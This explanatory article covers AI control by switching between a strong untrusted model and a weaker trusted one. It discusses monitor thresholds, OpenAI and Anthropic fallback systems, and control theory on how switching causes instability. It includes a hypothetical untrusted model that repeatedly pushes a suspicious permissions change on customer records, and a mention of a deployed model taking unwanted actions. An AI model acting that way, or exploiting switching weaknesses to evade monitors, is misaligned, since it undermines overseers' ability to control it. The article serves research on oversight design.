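# Stability risks when control switches between a capable untrusted model and a weaker trusted one

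## What is control switching between an untrusted and a trusted model?

In control switching, two AI models share a task and a monitor determines which one acts at any moment. The stronger model does most of the work, but it is called untrusted because its operators cannot assume it will behave well. The trusted model is weaker and makes more mistakes on hard problems, but its operators judge it safe to leave in charge. Control switching is part of AI control, the study of how to get useful work out of AI systems safely even if they turn out to have aims their operators would reject. Engineers design some machines in a similar way, with a simple, proven controller as a backup for a complicated one.

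A company would get better work from the untrusted model than from the trusted one, but running the untrusted model alone would be risky. Switching between the two could provide most of the stronger model's output at a lower risk, provided that the switching itself does no harm. Whether it does is an open question, as no published study appears to have tested two language models that pass control back and forth many times within one task.

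### A long coding task

Suppose a company wants to move its billing software to a new database. The job takes 300 actions, such as reading a file, editing code or running the tests. The untrusted model starts. Before each action runs, the monitor gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. If the score is above the deferral threshold, which the company has set at 0.6, the action does not run and the trusted model takes over from that point.

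The monitor's scores stay under 0.3 for the first forty steps. At step 41, the untrusted model proposes a script that changes who can read the customer records. The move may or may not require this change, and the monitor scores the script at 0.72. The trusted model takes over and makes a smaller, more cautious change, which scores 0.25. If the rule is to use the trusted model above 0.6 and the untrusted model below it, that low score immediately returns control to the untrusted model. Step 42 scores 0.55, so the untrusted model stays in control. At step 43, it returns to the unfinished work on permissions, and its next script scores 0.68, which switches control back to the trusted model.

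The job hardly changed between steps 41 and 43. The score fell because a different model was acting, and it rose once the first model resumed control.

Passing control to the trusted model is a hand-over, and returning it to the untrusted one is a hand-back. The mode is the model in charge at a given moment. The switching signal is the record of the mode over time. Here, the mode is untrusted for steps 1 to 40, trusted at 41, untrusted at 42 and trusted at 43. The state is everything about the task that the next model inherits, here the current code, the half-finished edits, the contents of both databases and the written history of the session. After a switch, each model continues from where the other left off, and the monitor may read the same history when it scores the next action.

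### Three different failures

Chattering is rapid switching back and forth around a threshold. If the permissions work takes twenty steps and the untrusted model's scores fluctuate between 0.55 and 0.65, control could switch a dozen times. Even if every action is sound, the switching wastes effort because each incoming model has to catch up on the task and neither keeps control long enough to finish a plan.

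A sustained or growing oscillation is a fault in the state, and it can occur even when switching is slow. Suppose the untrusted model starts splitting the billing code into new modules. After a hand-over, the trusted model finds tests failing in a layout it cannot follow, so it restores the old one. After the hand-back, the untrusted model starts splitting the code again. Each stint might last fifty steps. The oscillation is sustained if the count of failing tests runs 12, 5, 12, 5, and growing if it runs 12, 5, 20, 9, 34, with each peak higher than the last. In control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes, a controller is stable if it brings the system back towards the desired state after a disturbance. Both models could be stable in this sense when working alone, and either might have finished the job.

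The third failure, quality lost at each switch, can happen after a single switch. For example, the untrusted model may have worked out that an old table must be kept until the end of the month, but its reason may be in working notes that the trusted model never receives. Experiments have measured losses of this kind when one language model continues another's work. Small losses also add up. If each switch reduced the quality of the work by 1%, thirty switches would leave about 74% of the original quality, even without oscillation.

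A log of switches can therefore be misleading. A session with only two switches has not chattered, but it may have lost something at each one. In a session with long, regular stints, the switching signal can look stable while the code keeps changing back and forth.

### OpenAI's rerouting of cybersecurity requests

AI companies already pass live work from a stronger model to a weaker one, but they do this to stop users from misusing the stronger model. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for long programming tasks and the first it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a fast classifier that picked out content about cybersecurity and a slower reasoning model that then judged how dangerous that content was. OpenAI used the results, among other things, to route some high-risk traffic to less capable models.

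OpenAI tuned this monitor to miss little, which means it raises more false alarms. On a test set of deliberately hard examples, the reasoning model caught 77.8% of the user prompts it should have flagged and 88.8% of the responses. Its precision, meaning the share of its flags that were correct, was 37.1% for prompts and 24.1% for responses, so about three in four flagged responses were false alarms. Everyday traffic is easier, and the rate there could be quite different. A false alarm has all the drawbacks of a switch without making anything safer, and OpenAI warned in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that its safeguards might affect developers doing legitimate security work.

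In *Ask HN* (2026), a thread on the forum Hacker News, one such developer described working with GPT-5.3-Codex since the morning of 12 February and noticing in the afternoon that it had become slower and felt different. According to a log the developer posted, GPT-5.2 had answered. According to a passage that a participant pasted into *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users could regain the stronger model by verifying their identity, and OpenAI planned to add notices about rerouting. The developer on Hacker News later wrote that the rerouting had returned despite verification. This is one user's account, but it describes repeated switching in a deployed product, and the user could feel the difference each time.

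OpenAI has since withdrawn both models from its Codex programming tool for ChatGPT subscribers, according to another forum thread, titled *GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex have been sunset in Codex with ChatGPT subscriptions*. With the later GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI instead pauses a flagged request while an extra automated check runs, then either lets the same model's answer continue or withholds it. The user can choose to retry on a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but this control does not switch models silently. If an account has many recent flags, the extra checks can apply to all its requests for a while, whatever their subject, and new flags extend that period. OpenAI's current help page, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, describes the same basic choice between continuing after the check and withholding the content.

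OpenAI can cut off access entirely for programmers who use its most cyber-capable models through the API, the interface for other software. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* mentions a seven-day period for such limits and says OpenAI expects them to affect "only a small portion of traffic", but gives no figure.

### Anthropic's fallback from Fable to Opus

Anthropic's version is closer to the billing example because a weaker model continues the same conversation. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it ran separate AI classifiers alongside the model to look for misuse. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or one aimed at copying the model's abilities, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also covertly limited Fable 5's usefulness for AI research and dropped the policy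 after a backlash. Anthropic then made AI research requests fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, according to a company statement quoted by Willison in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*.

The fallback models have changed since. For the current Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* lists Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, chemistry and the development of frontier language models. Attempts to extract the model's private reasoning are blocked outright. There can also be more than two modes. The newer Opus 5.5 also falls back to Opus 5 or Opus 4.8, depending on the subject, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

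At launch, Anthropic said these switches happened in under 5% of sessions on average. A session with ten switches counts the same as a session with one in that figure, and the average includes people who never raise the sensitive subjects. Anthropic had set the classifiers to flag even many requests that were probably harmless, which amounts to a low deferral threshold. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July after a suspension under US export controls, a new classifier flagged harmless requests during routine coding and debugging more often than before, as Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

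The fallback rate then fell. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported in August that a retrained classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in testing. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the same 85% reduction for medical and biology questions when Fable 5.1 was released in September, possibly describing the same improvement. It also reported roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. Neither percentage is enough to calculate the new share of all sessions with a fallback, and Anthropic still advises people doing routine cybersecurity work to expect high fallback rates.

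Whether a session returns to the stronger model depends on how the user accesses that model. In Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays on Opus until the user manually switches back. This default rules out chattering because control passes to the weaker model once and doesn't return automatically. However, the weaker model then does the rest of the job. In the billing example, a flag at step 41 would leave it 260 of the 300 steps.

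A user who switches back may trigger the same flag again, because the classifiers read the whole conversation, including files and search results, and the flagged material remains in the context that both models share. For this reason, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, advise developers to keep the rest of the conversation on the fallback model.

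Developers have to turn fallback on in the API. Once a conversation has fallen back, "sticky routing" sends its later requests straight to the weaker model for about an hour, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Anthropic says this is meant to avoid paying for attempts that the classifier would predictably decline again. Sticky routing resembles a loose minimum stay on the weaker model, since Anthropic tells developers to be ready for the stronger model to be tried again at any time. A conversation that runs all day with the flagged text still in its history could switch to the weaker model and back several times.

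The API documentation also specifies what state the fallback model receives. If a classifier interrupts a streamed answer partway through, the fallback model continues from the text written so far, but it does not receive the first model's reasoning or unfinished tool calls. If the answer was not streaming, the fallback model starts without any of the partial output. When several agents work in one session, only the flagged agent moves to the weaker model, as Bricken and colleagues point out, so both models can be in use in the same session.

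Researchers could study switching signals from such systems today. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* describes how Inspect, a testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute, logs which model served each request. Its fallback total includes requests that sticky routing sent to the fallback model, so it measures time spent in the weaker mode more than the number of switches. Chattering would show up in the separate record of hand-overs.

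### Misuse and distrust

Both companies built these fallbacks to guard against users who might misuse a capable model. The weaker model takes over because it is less able to give dangerous help, and it need not be considered better behaved. Anthropic's own assessment at launch found that the model underlying Fable 5 showed a low level of misaligned behaviour, similar to that of Opus 4.8. The fallbacks are triggered by the user's subject, which tends to persist through a conversation, whereas a suspicion score for a model's own actions may rise and fall from one step to the next. A fallback rate under 5% is therefore a poor guide to how often control would switch if the model itself were under suspicion.

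OpenAI runs monitors for that second purpose. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one that the company added after a long-running model took unwanted actions during internal use. It can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false. In September 2026, OpenAI extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes in general terms how alerts inside the company page staff who can stop the work. OpenAI warns that an API conversation cannot resume once the monitor has ended it. In OpenAI's descriptions of these systems, the work waits for a person or stops, and no weaker model takes over.

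## How can two stable controllers become unstable when switched?

When a weaker controller takes over and later hands back control, the pair may behave badly even if each controller works well alone. In *Hybrid Dynamical Systems*, an engineering handbook chapter, Lin and Antsaklis (2009) point out that switching between stable controllers can drive a system ever further from its target, and that careful switching between unstable ones can bring it back. Both effects can occur in a system whose state is just two numbers, which is small enough to work through by hand.

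### Stability and Lyapunov functions

A marble pushed in a bowl rolls back and forth across the bottom until friction brings it to rest. The marble is stable because it returns after a disturbance, but its distance from the bottom does not fall steadily. The distance drops to zero each time the marble passes the bottom, then grows again. The marble's energy, which combines its height and speed, keeps falling.

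A Lyapunov function generalizes the idea of energy to systems of any kind. It assigns each state a number that is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and falls as the controller runs. Finding such a function proves that the system is stable, so an engineer doesn't have to work out the system's path.

The usual definition of stability allows a system to move away from its target at first. *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, 2007) defines a system as exponentially stable if its distance from the target always stays below the starting distance times a constant M times a factor that decays exponentially. M can be larger than 1. If M is 5, the distance may grow fivefold under a stable controller before it shrinks. If control switches during that early growth, the distance may never shrink.

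Shorten and colleagues deal mostly with linear systems, in which every change in the state is a fixed weighted sum of the state's current values. Every stable linear system has a Lyapunov function, but two stable systems may need different functions. In the billing job, loosely speaking, the untrusted model's Lyapunov function would be the amount of code still to be split into modules, and the trusted model's would be the number of failing tests.

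### An oscillation from two stable controllers

Lu and Mo (2021), in *Safe Linear-Quadratic Dual Control with Almost Sure Performance Guarantee*, studied an arrangement similar to a capable model with a trusted backup. A controller learned from data normally runs the system. If the state strays too far from the target, a conservative fallback takes over for several steps. Lu and Mo lengthen the fallback period over time, and they use an example at the end of the paper to explain why it needs to last more than one step.

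The state in the example is a pair of errors, x and y, both zero at the target. Each step multiplies the state by one of two matrices, A0 when the fallback is in charge and A1 when the normal controller is:

- A0 has rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), so it turns (x, y) into (0.5x + 2y, 0.5y).
- A1 has rows (0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5), so it turns (x, y) into (0.5x, 2x + 0.5y).

Both halve each error, but A0 also adds twice the second error to the first, and A1 adds twice the first to the second.

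Each matrix has a spectral radius of 0.5. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction that it does not turn. The spectral radius is the largest eigenvalue, ignoring signs, and it gives the long-run growth per step when the same matrix is applied repeatedly. If it is below 1, the state eventually dies away, so A0 and A1 are both stable. But the state can move away from the target first. Starting from (0, 1), A0 gives (2, 0.5), then (2, 0.25), then (1.5, 0.125), so the distance from the target roughly doubles before it starts to fall.

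A suitable Lyapunov function for A0 is x² + 16y², which falls by at least a third at every step. The heavy weight on y accounts for how strongly y affects x at the next step. A1 swaps the roles of x and y, so 16x² + y² works for it. Applying A0 once to the state (0, 1) lowers A0's function from 16 to 8 but raises A1's from 1 to 64.25.

Lu and Mo's rule switches controllers based on the norm, which is the straight-line distance from the target. If the norm is at least 1, A0 acts for one step, and then the rule is applied again. Otherwise, A1 acts. Starting from (0.1, 1), the path is as follows.

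| Step | State (x, y) | Norm | A0's own measure | Acts next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.10, 1.00) | 1.01 | 16.0 | A0 |
| 1 | (2.05, 0.50) | 2.11 | 8.2 | A0 |
| 2 | (2.03, 0.25) | 2.04 | 5.1 | A0 |
| 3 | (1.51, 0.13) | 1.52 | 2.5 | A0 |
| 4 | (1.01, 0.06) | 1.01 | 1.1 | A0 |
| 5 | (0.63, 0.03) | 0.63 | 0.4 | A1 |
| 6 | (0.31, 1.27) | 1.31 | 26.0 | A0 |
| 7 | (2.70, 0.64) | 2.77 | 13.8 | A0 |
| 8 | (2.62, 0.32) | 2.64 | 8.5 | A0 |
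| 9 | (1.95, 0.16) | 1.95 | 4.2 | A0 |
| 10 | (1.29, 0.08) | 1.29 | 1.8 | A0 |
| 11 | (0.80, 0.04) | 0.81 | 0.7 | A1 |
| 12 | (0.40, 1.63) | 1.68 | 42.6 | A0 |
| 13 | (3.46, 0.81) | 3.55 | 22.6 | A0 |

The fallback takes over because the norm has reached 1, and its first step makes the norm much larger. Over the next few steps, it brings the norm below 1. But the remaining error is almost all in x, which A1 turns into a large y, and A0 initially handles a large y worst. A single step of A1 therefore undoes all of the fallback's progress. By the fallback's own measure, the state was at 16.0 when the fallback first took over and at 26.0 the second time.

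This oscillation never dies out. Whenever A0 returns control to A1, the norm is between about 0.6 and 1, and one step of A1 always lifts it above 1 again. So control keeps alternating between one step of A1 and five or six steps of A0. After the first round, the norm peaks between about 2.6 and 4.4 in every round. From the same start, either controller alone would have brought the state to zero. A minimum fallback period of two steps also does so, as Lu and Mo found.

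The threshold at least keeps the errors bounded, because A0 stays active while the norm is high. Strict alternation is much worse. One step of A0 followed by one of A1 multiplies the state by A1A0, which has rows (0.25, 1) and (1, 4.25) and a spectral radius of about 4.49. From the same start, the norm after each of the first four pairs of steps is 1.0, 4.5, 20 and 90. Ten pairs would multiply it by more than three million.

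Lin and Antsaklis explain that frequent switches can add energy to the system faster than the controllers absorb it. Each controller has its own measure of the state, so the measured value can jump at a switch even though the state does not. At step 5, the fallback's measure is 0.4, while A1's measure of the same state is 6.3. For this pair of functions, the value can grow by a factor of up to 16 at a switch, and this limit is called the jump factor, μ.

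### Controllers with a memory of their own

A0 and A1 carry over only the shared state between switches. Many real controllers also keep internal records, such as a running estimate of something they cannot measure directly. *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (Eslami and Yu, 2026) simulated a system that switched between two designs, one that reacted directly to the state and one that used such an estimate. Each design was stable alone. The system became unstable when it switched frequently, because the switching kept disturbing the internal records, but it remained stable when it switched infrequently.

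Eslami and Yu also warn against always choosing the mode that looks best at the moment. If this causes a lot of switching while a controller is still adjusting its own settings, the system may become unstable. They did not test this rule by itself. In their main comparison of a stable and an unstable run, the unstable run had faster adaptation and longer delays as well as shorter stays in each mode, so the simulation cannot show how much of the instability came from switching. The A0 and A1 example has neither adaptation nor delay, so it is clearer evidence that switching alone can cause instability.

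### What a common Lyapunov function guarantees

The instability arises because each controller reduces a different measure. If a single function fell whichever controller was active, it would fall at every step under any switching signal, and the system would be stable however badly the thresholds were set. Engineers call such a function a common Lyapunov function.

A0 and A1 cannot share a Lyapunov function. If one function decreased under both, it would also decrease over a step of A0 followed by a step of A1. But repeating that pair of steps makes the state grow without limit, and no Lyapunov function can keep decreasing while that happens.

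For linear systems, the converse also holds. Shorten and colleagues review a series of proofs that any linear system that is stable under every switching signal must have a common Lyapunov function, in both continuous and discrete time. So if a pair of controllers has none, some pattern of switching will make the system unstable. That pattern may never occur in practice, so engineers often limit the switching instead of giving up on the pair.

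Some pairs are safe because of their structure. If two stable controllers commute, meaning their order makes no difference, any mixture of steps has the same effect as all of the first controller's steps followed by all of the second's, and both runs shrink the state. A common function also exists if both controllers pass errors in the same direction, say from y to x but never back. A0 and A1 pass errors in opposite directions, so an error can move from one variable to the other and back, growing each time.

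A common function can be hard to find even when one exists. The easiest kind to look for is quadratic, a weighted sum of squares and products like x² + 16y². Lin and Antsaklis give a pair of systems that has no common quadratic function but is still stable under any switching, because a more complicated common function exists. So failing to find a quadratic one doesn't prove that switching can cause instability.

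A weaker test applies to a particular pattern of switching. Each controller has its own Lyapunov function, whose value is recorded every time that controller takes over. Lin and Antsaklis show that the system is stable if each controller's recorded values keep falling by enough from one takeover to the next, even if the function rises in between. The oscillation above fails this test because A0's values at its first four takeovers are 16.0, 26.0, 42.6 and 25.0.

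### When switching stabilises unstable controllers

Switching can also make two unstable controllers stable. Suppose that at each step the first controller doubles an error x and cuts another error y to a quarter, while the second cuts x to a quarter and doubles y. Used alone, either controller would let one error keep doubling. If they alternate, each error doubles once and shrinks to a quarter once, so both errors halve every two steps.

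Switching can also stabilise systems that are unstable on their own, and Lin and Antsaklis describe a line of research on choosing switching rules that do this. For two linear systems in continuous time, a switching rule can make a quadratic Lyapunov function fall steadily if and only if some fixed weighted average of the two systems is stable.

An untrusted controller that would eventually fail alone can thus form a stable pair with a backup that undoes its drift in time. The pair's stability then depends on continued switching. In the doubling example, staying with either controller for long is dangerous, so a rule that slowed switching would do harm.

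### Why blending is no automatic cure

If abrupt switches cause the instability, blending the two controllers might help. When actions are numbers, such as a steering angle or a motor's force, a system can apply a weighted average of the two controllers' actions, such as 50% of each, and shift the weights gradually.

Blending A0 and A1 is a bad idea because the result can be unstable, even though both are stable and no switching occurs. Their equal blend has rows (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5) and a spectral radius of 1.5, so it turns (1, 1) into (1.5, 1.5) and then into (2.25, 2.25). Every fixed blend that gives A0 between about 7% and 93% of the weight is unstable. This happens because the blend passes errors in both directions at once.

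Lin and Antsaklis report that a discrete-time linear system is stable under every switching signal if and only if it is stable under every blend, including blends whose weights change at each step. So if any blend of two controllers is unstable, some way of switching between them is unstable too.

*Certifying Black-Box Policies With Stability for Nonlinear Control* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studies how to combine a learned controller, which often performs better but has no guarantees, with a stabilising one based on a rough model of the system. It proves a result about systems where a controller can push on each part of the state independently. For almost any linear controller and any fixed weights, there is a second linear controller that is stable alone but makes the weighted blend of the two unstable. The details are in the preprint, *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based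 Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* (2022).

The proof constructs the second controller with small eigenvalues, which make it stable, and one very large entry that passes errors from one part of the state to another. The first controller passes some error back, so blending the two creates a feedback loop. A0 and A1 are a mild example of this.

"Almost any" allows for two exceptions. The preprint's wording of the theorem excludes only a first controller that removes every error in one step. It must also exclude one that shrinks all errors by the same factor without mixing them, because blending such a controller with any stable linear partner is safe. A lemma in the proof does make this exception. More importantly, the theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that a bad partner exists, but not how often two controllers designed for the same job would be unstable together.

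### A weight that only falls

As a remedy, Li and colleagues start with all the weight on the learned controller and only ever shift it towards the stabilising one, so the system cannot oscillate between the two. At every step, the learned controller's share falls by at least a fixed amount, and by more if its recent actions look poor, until either the state reaches the target or the stabilising controller has full control. Anthropic's apps apply the same one-way rule by default, but the change is sudden. When a conversation falls back to the weaker model, it switches all at once and stays there.

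Li and colleagues proved that this scheme is stable if the real system is close enough to the rough model. The guarantee gets weaker the longer the learned controller keeps some weight, because the state may grow in the meantime.

The scheme was tested on electric-car charging, using a learned controller trained on data from before the COVID-19 pandemic. Working from home then changed when people plugged in. On pre-pandemic data, the combined controller's average reward was 1,489, about 7% below the 1,602 of the learned controller alone. On data from after the disruption, it was 1,951, about 27% above the learned controller's 1,540. The combined controller is therefore worth using only if conditions are likely to change.

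The drawback is that the better controller's weight must end up close to zero after a finite number of steps, however well it performs, as Shen, Wierman and Qu (2024) argue in *Combining Model-based Controller and ML Advice via Convex Reparameterization*. On a long job, this could lose most of the benefit of having that controller.

Shen and colleagues' alternative has both controllers respond to the "natural state", the state the system would be in if no controller had acted. Normally, each responds to the current state, which includes the effects of the other's actions. In a linear system, a fixed blend of controllers that respond to the natural state produces exactly the weighted average of the paths each would produce alone, so if both paths die away, their average does too. An equal blend of A0 and A1 would then settle down, whereas the ordinary blend grows by half at every step.

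The learned controller's weight can now rise as well as fall. It gets full weight while the path it would have produced alone stays within a set limit. If that path goes outside the limit, its weight drops just enough to keep the blended state roughly within it. In the basic version, the system must be linear and must settle on its own without control, and the designer must know its equations well enough to calculate what would have happened without any control. Shen and colleagues relax some of these requirements for systems that change over time or are modeled imperfectly.

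## How long must each controller stay in charge?

Slower switching gives each controller time to recover from the last switch. The simplest way to enforce this is a dwell time, the minimum time a mode must stay active before the next switch. *Input-to-State Stability of Switched Systems under Dwell-Time Conditions* (Tanwani, 2022) traces the idea to Morse's 1996 work on supervisors, which choose among several candidate controllers for a machine whose behaviour is only roughly known. *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Hespanha and Morse, 1999) showed that the time between switches only needs to be long enough on average.

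### The dwell-time condition

The condition depends on the decay rate, λ, and the last section's jump factor, μ. Each controller's own Lyapunov function shrinks at rate λ or faster while that controller is active, so after a stay of length τ it is at most e^(−λτ) times its starting value. At a switch, the Lyapunov value can grow by at most a factor of μ.

The derivation follows the active controller's function through one stay and one switch:

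1. The stay begins with the function at some value V.
2. By the end of the stay, the value is at most e^(−λτ)V.
3. Control switches, and the new controller's function starts at no more than μe^(−λτ)V.

The new stay starts at a lower value than the old one if μe^(−λτ) is less than 1, that is, if τ is greater than ln μ / λ. If every stay exceeds this bound by at least some fixed margin, the starting values shrink by at least a fixed factor each time. The starting values and the distance from the target then both fall toward zero, whatever the exact timing of the switches.

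Suppose the billing job had such a measure, a switch could multiply it by up to 4, and each step under either model reduced it by 5%. Then λ would be about 0.051 per step, and each model would have to stay in charge for at least 28 steps. Raising μ from 4 to 16 would only roughly double the stay, to 55 steps, because the bound depends on the logarithm of μ. Halving λ would also roughly double it.

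So far, only the measure changes at a switch. A hand-over could also damage the state itself, for instance by losing half-finished work. *Analysis of Time-Controlled Switched Systems by Stability Preserving Mappings* (Zhai, Hu and colleagues, 2002) covers this case with a proof that uses the distance from the target directly. Suppose a controller left alone for a time t brings the distance to at most Me^(−ηt) times its starting value, where M allows for temporary growth, and a switch can multiply the distance by up to β. Each stay then makes net progress if it lasts longer than ln(βM) / η. The minimum stay again grows only logarithmically with the damage at each switch.

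### The minimum stay for A0 and A1

The two matrices from the last section are simple enough that we can find the exact answer. Applying A0 for k steps turns (x, y) into (x + 4ky, y) divided by 2^k, and A1 does the same with x and y swapped. The 4k term causes the temporary growth, but the repeated halving eventually outweighs it. If the controllers alternate and each stays in charge for k steps, the long-run growth over each cycle of 2k steps is as follows.

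| Steps in each stay | Growth per cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.49 |
| 2 | 4.12 |
| 3 | 2.28 |
| 4 | 1.008 |
| 5 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.14 |

Stays of four steps just fail, with the state growing by 0.8% per cycle. Stays of five steps shrink it by about 61%.

Five steps are also enough when the stays have different lengths. Whatever the starting state, five steps of either controller reduce the distance from the target to at most 0.63 times its starting value, and longer stays reduce it further. Four steps can leave it at 1.004 times its starting value, so the minimum dwell time for this pair is five steps. If every switch also doubled both errors, the minimum would rise to six.

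Lu and Mo found that a minimum of two steps on the fallback was enough to stop their oscillation. Their minimum can be shorter than five steps because their rule switches only when the distance crosses a threshold, while a five-step dwell time protects against every possible timing of switches.

### Choosing the measure

For larger systems, engineers usually use the bound ln μ / λ, whose value depends on the Lyapunov functions they choose. For A0 and A1, suitable functions have the form x² + wy² and wx² + y², where w is a weight, set to 16 in the last section. A larger w makes each function fall faster but also makes the two differ more at a switch.

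| Weight w | Value left after each step, at most | Jump factor μ | Bound ln μ / λ | Whole steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.65 | 16 | 6.54 | 7 |
| 64 | 0.41 | 64 | 4.67 | 5 |
| 1,024 | 0.28 | 1,024 | 5.50 | 6 |

Every row uses the same controllers. With a weight of 16, an engineer would make every stay two steps longer than necessary, while with 64 the bound happens to equal the true minimum.

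The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) presents a sharper test that does not use the jump factor, a theorem by Geromel and Colaneri for systems that move in steps. Each controller's function must fall at every step while that controller is active. T is then a safe dwell time if the incoming controller's function after T steps is always lower than the outgoing controller's function was at the start of its stay. For A0 and A1 with a weight of 16, the second controller's value is at most 0.41 times the first's after five steps, so this test gives the correct answer of five, while the jump-factor bound gives seven. The jump-factor bound is higher because it is calculated for the worst possible state at every switch, but a controller that has just run for five steps cannot leave the system in that state. For linear systems, standard software can search for functions that pass the test.

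### The average dwell-time condition

A strict minimum stay forbids any quick return, even if control rarely switches during the rest of the job. An average dwell time instead limits how often control can switch over longer periods. Any interval of length T can contain at most N0 + T/τ switches, where τ is now the average dwell time and N0, the chatter bound, allows for short bursts of switching.

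The derivation combines the same gains and losses over the whole interval. With N switches, the measure at the end is at most μ^N e^(−λT) times its starting value. Substituting the limit on N gives μ^N0 multiplied by e^(−(λ − ln μ / τ)T). The first factor doesn't grow with time, and the second shrinks to zero if τ is greater than ln μ / λ, the same bound as before. Hespanha and Morse proved that, for any suitable family of stable linear controllers, some average dwell time is long enough for stability whatever the chatter bound.

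Kundu and Chatterjee (2017), in *Stabilizing switching signals*, describe the chatter bound as a reserve of extra switches. The reserve can be pictured as a counter, similar to a formulation in Tanwani's slides, that holds up to N0 credits. Each switch uses one credit, and a new credit accumulates over each period of length τ. A system that has used all its credits can switch only once per period until slower switching rebuilds the reserve. In the billing job, a reserve of three would permit the three quick switches at steps 41 to 43, but the next switch would have to wait.

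The fixed effect of extra switches still matters in a job that ends. For A0 and A1 with a weight of 64, three extra switches can multiply the measure by 64³, or about 262,000, and it takes 14 steps of decay to cancel that. Those 14 steps would hardly matter in a job of thousands, but a burst of switches near the end might leave no time to recover.

It is also unsafe to reuse a working minimum stay as an average. *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (Della Rossa and Tanwani, 2024) gives a counterexample with two stable modes that both make the state spiral towards the target. The system is stable if every stay lasts at least 2.1 seconds. Suppose control leaves the first mode after 1.11 seconds, when the state is furthest from the target, and stays in the second for 4.71 seconds. The average stay is 2.91 seconds, yet the state grows by about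 10% per cycle. A long enough average would restore stability, but the engineer has to calculate it from the stability condition for average stays.

The required average stay can also differ between modes, as in Kundu and Chatterjee's version, where each mode has its own decay rate and jump factor. If the untrusted model in the billing example reduced the measure by 20% per step and the trusted model by 5%, with a jump factor of 4 for both, the untrusted model would need stays of 7 steps and the trusted model 28. The weaker controller needs the longer stay because it takes longer to bring the measure back down after a switch. A single rule for both would have to use the slower rate and require 28 steps from each.

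### Sufficient but not necessary

Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary, as Kundu and Chatterjee stress, so a system that violates them may still be stable. For example, repeating one step of A1 followed by six steps of A0 shrinks the state to about 0.77 times its size per cycle, even though the average stay of 3.5 steps is below the bound of 4.67. With five steps of A0, the state grows by 28% per cycle. Lu and Mo's threshold rule alternates between these two patterns, which helps explain why their oscillation neither dies out nor grows without limit.

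Switching patterns with the same average stay can also have different effects. Alternating four steps of each controller makes the state grow, but three steps of A1 followed by five of A0 shrinks it by about 5% per cycle. For this pair, equal stays are the worst way to divide an eight-step cycle. The average dwell-time condition does not distinguish between the two patterns and certifies neither.

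Below the bound, lengthening the stays can make a stable system unstable. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Discrete-Time Switched Linear Systems* (2021) gives an example with two modes that is stable if every stay lasts at least 15 steps. When all stays are the same length and shorter than 15 steps, the system is unstable at 6, 7, 8 and 14 steps but stable at every other length. Increasing the stays from 13 steps to 14 would therefore destabilise it. Testing a few lengths and assuming that all longer ones are safe is risky unless a proof covers them.

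A poor choice of Lyapunov functions can make a safe system fail the test, as happened with the weight of 16. Della Rossa and Tanwani proved that suitable functions exist if the system has a strong form of stability in which the limit on the state depends on how many switches have occurred. Their proof also covers nonlinear systems, but it doesn't make the functions easy to find.

For some nonlinear controllers, no minimum stay is long enough. The derivation assumes that the measure shrinks at a steady exponential rate and that a finite jump factor exists, which stable linear controllers can always satisfy. Tanwani describes two stable controllers whose actions weaken as the state nears the target. Switching between them can send the state around the target in a closed loop. Smaller loops of the same shape take longer to complete, so some loop is slow enough to satisfy any given minimum stay.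 The state then remains bounded but never reaches the target. If the controllers are too weak far from the target, a large enough initial error can grow without limit, however long the minimum stay.

Engineers may also not know the dynamics well enough to calculate λ and μ. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026) studies learned and fallback controllers for systems whose dynamics must be estimated from data. It calculates minimum stays from the estimates and bounds how far those stays can be from the ones the true dynamics would require.

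### When one controller is unstable

The conditions so far assume that both controllers are stable, which operators cannot assume of an untrusted one. If it is unstable, a minimum stay can do harm by keeping it in charge while the state gets worse. Hespanha and Morse warn that with nonlinear systems a forced stay can even lead to "finite escape", where the state becomes infinite before the supervisor is allowed to switch.

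In *Stability analysis of switched systems with stable and unstable subsystems*, Zhai and colleagues (2001) studied linear systems with both stable and unstable modes. According to their 2002 paper's summary of the result, such a system is exponentially stable if the average dwell time is long enough and the total time in unstable modes is short enough relative to the time in stable ones.

Suppose the measure shrinks at rate λs in the stable mode and grows at rate λu in the unstable one. If we ignore the switches for now, the measure shrinks overall when λs times the stable time is greater than λu times the unstable time. The share of time in the unstable mode must therefore be less than λs / (λs + λu). An overall decay rate of r requires a ratio of stable to unstable time of at least (λu + r) / (λs − r).

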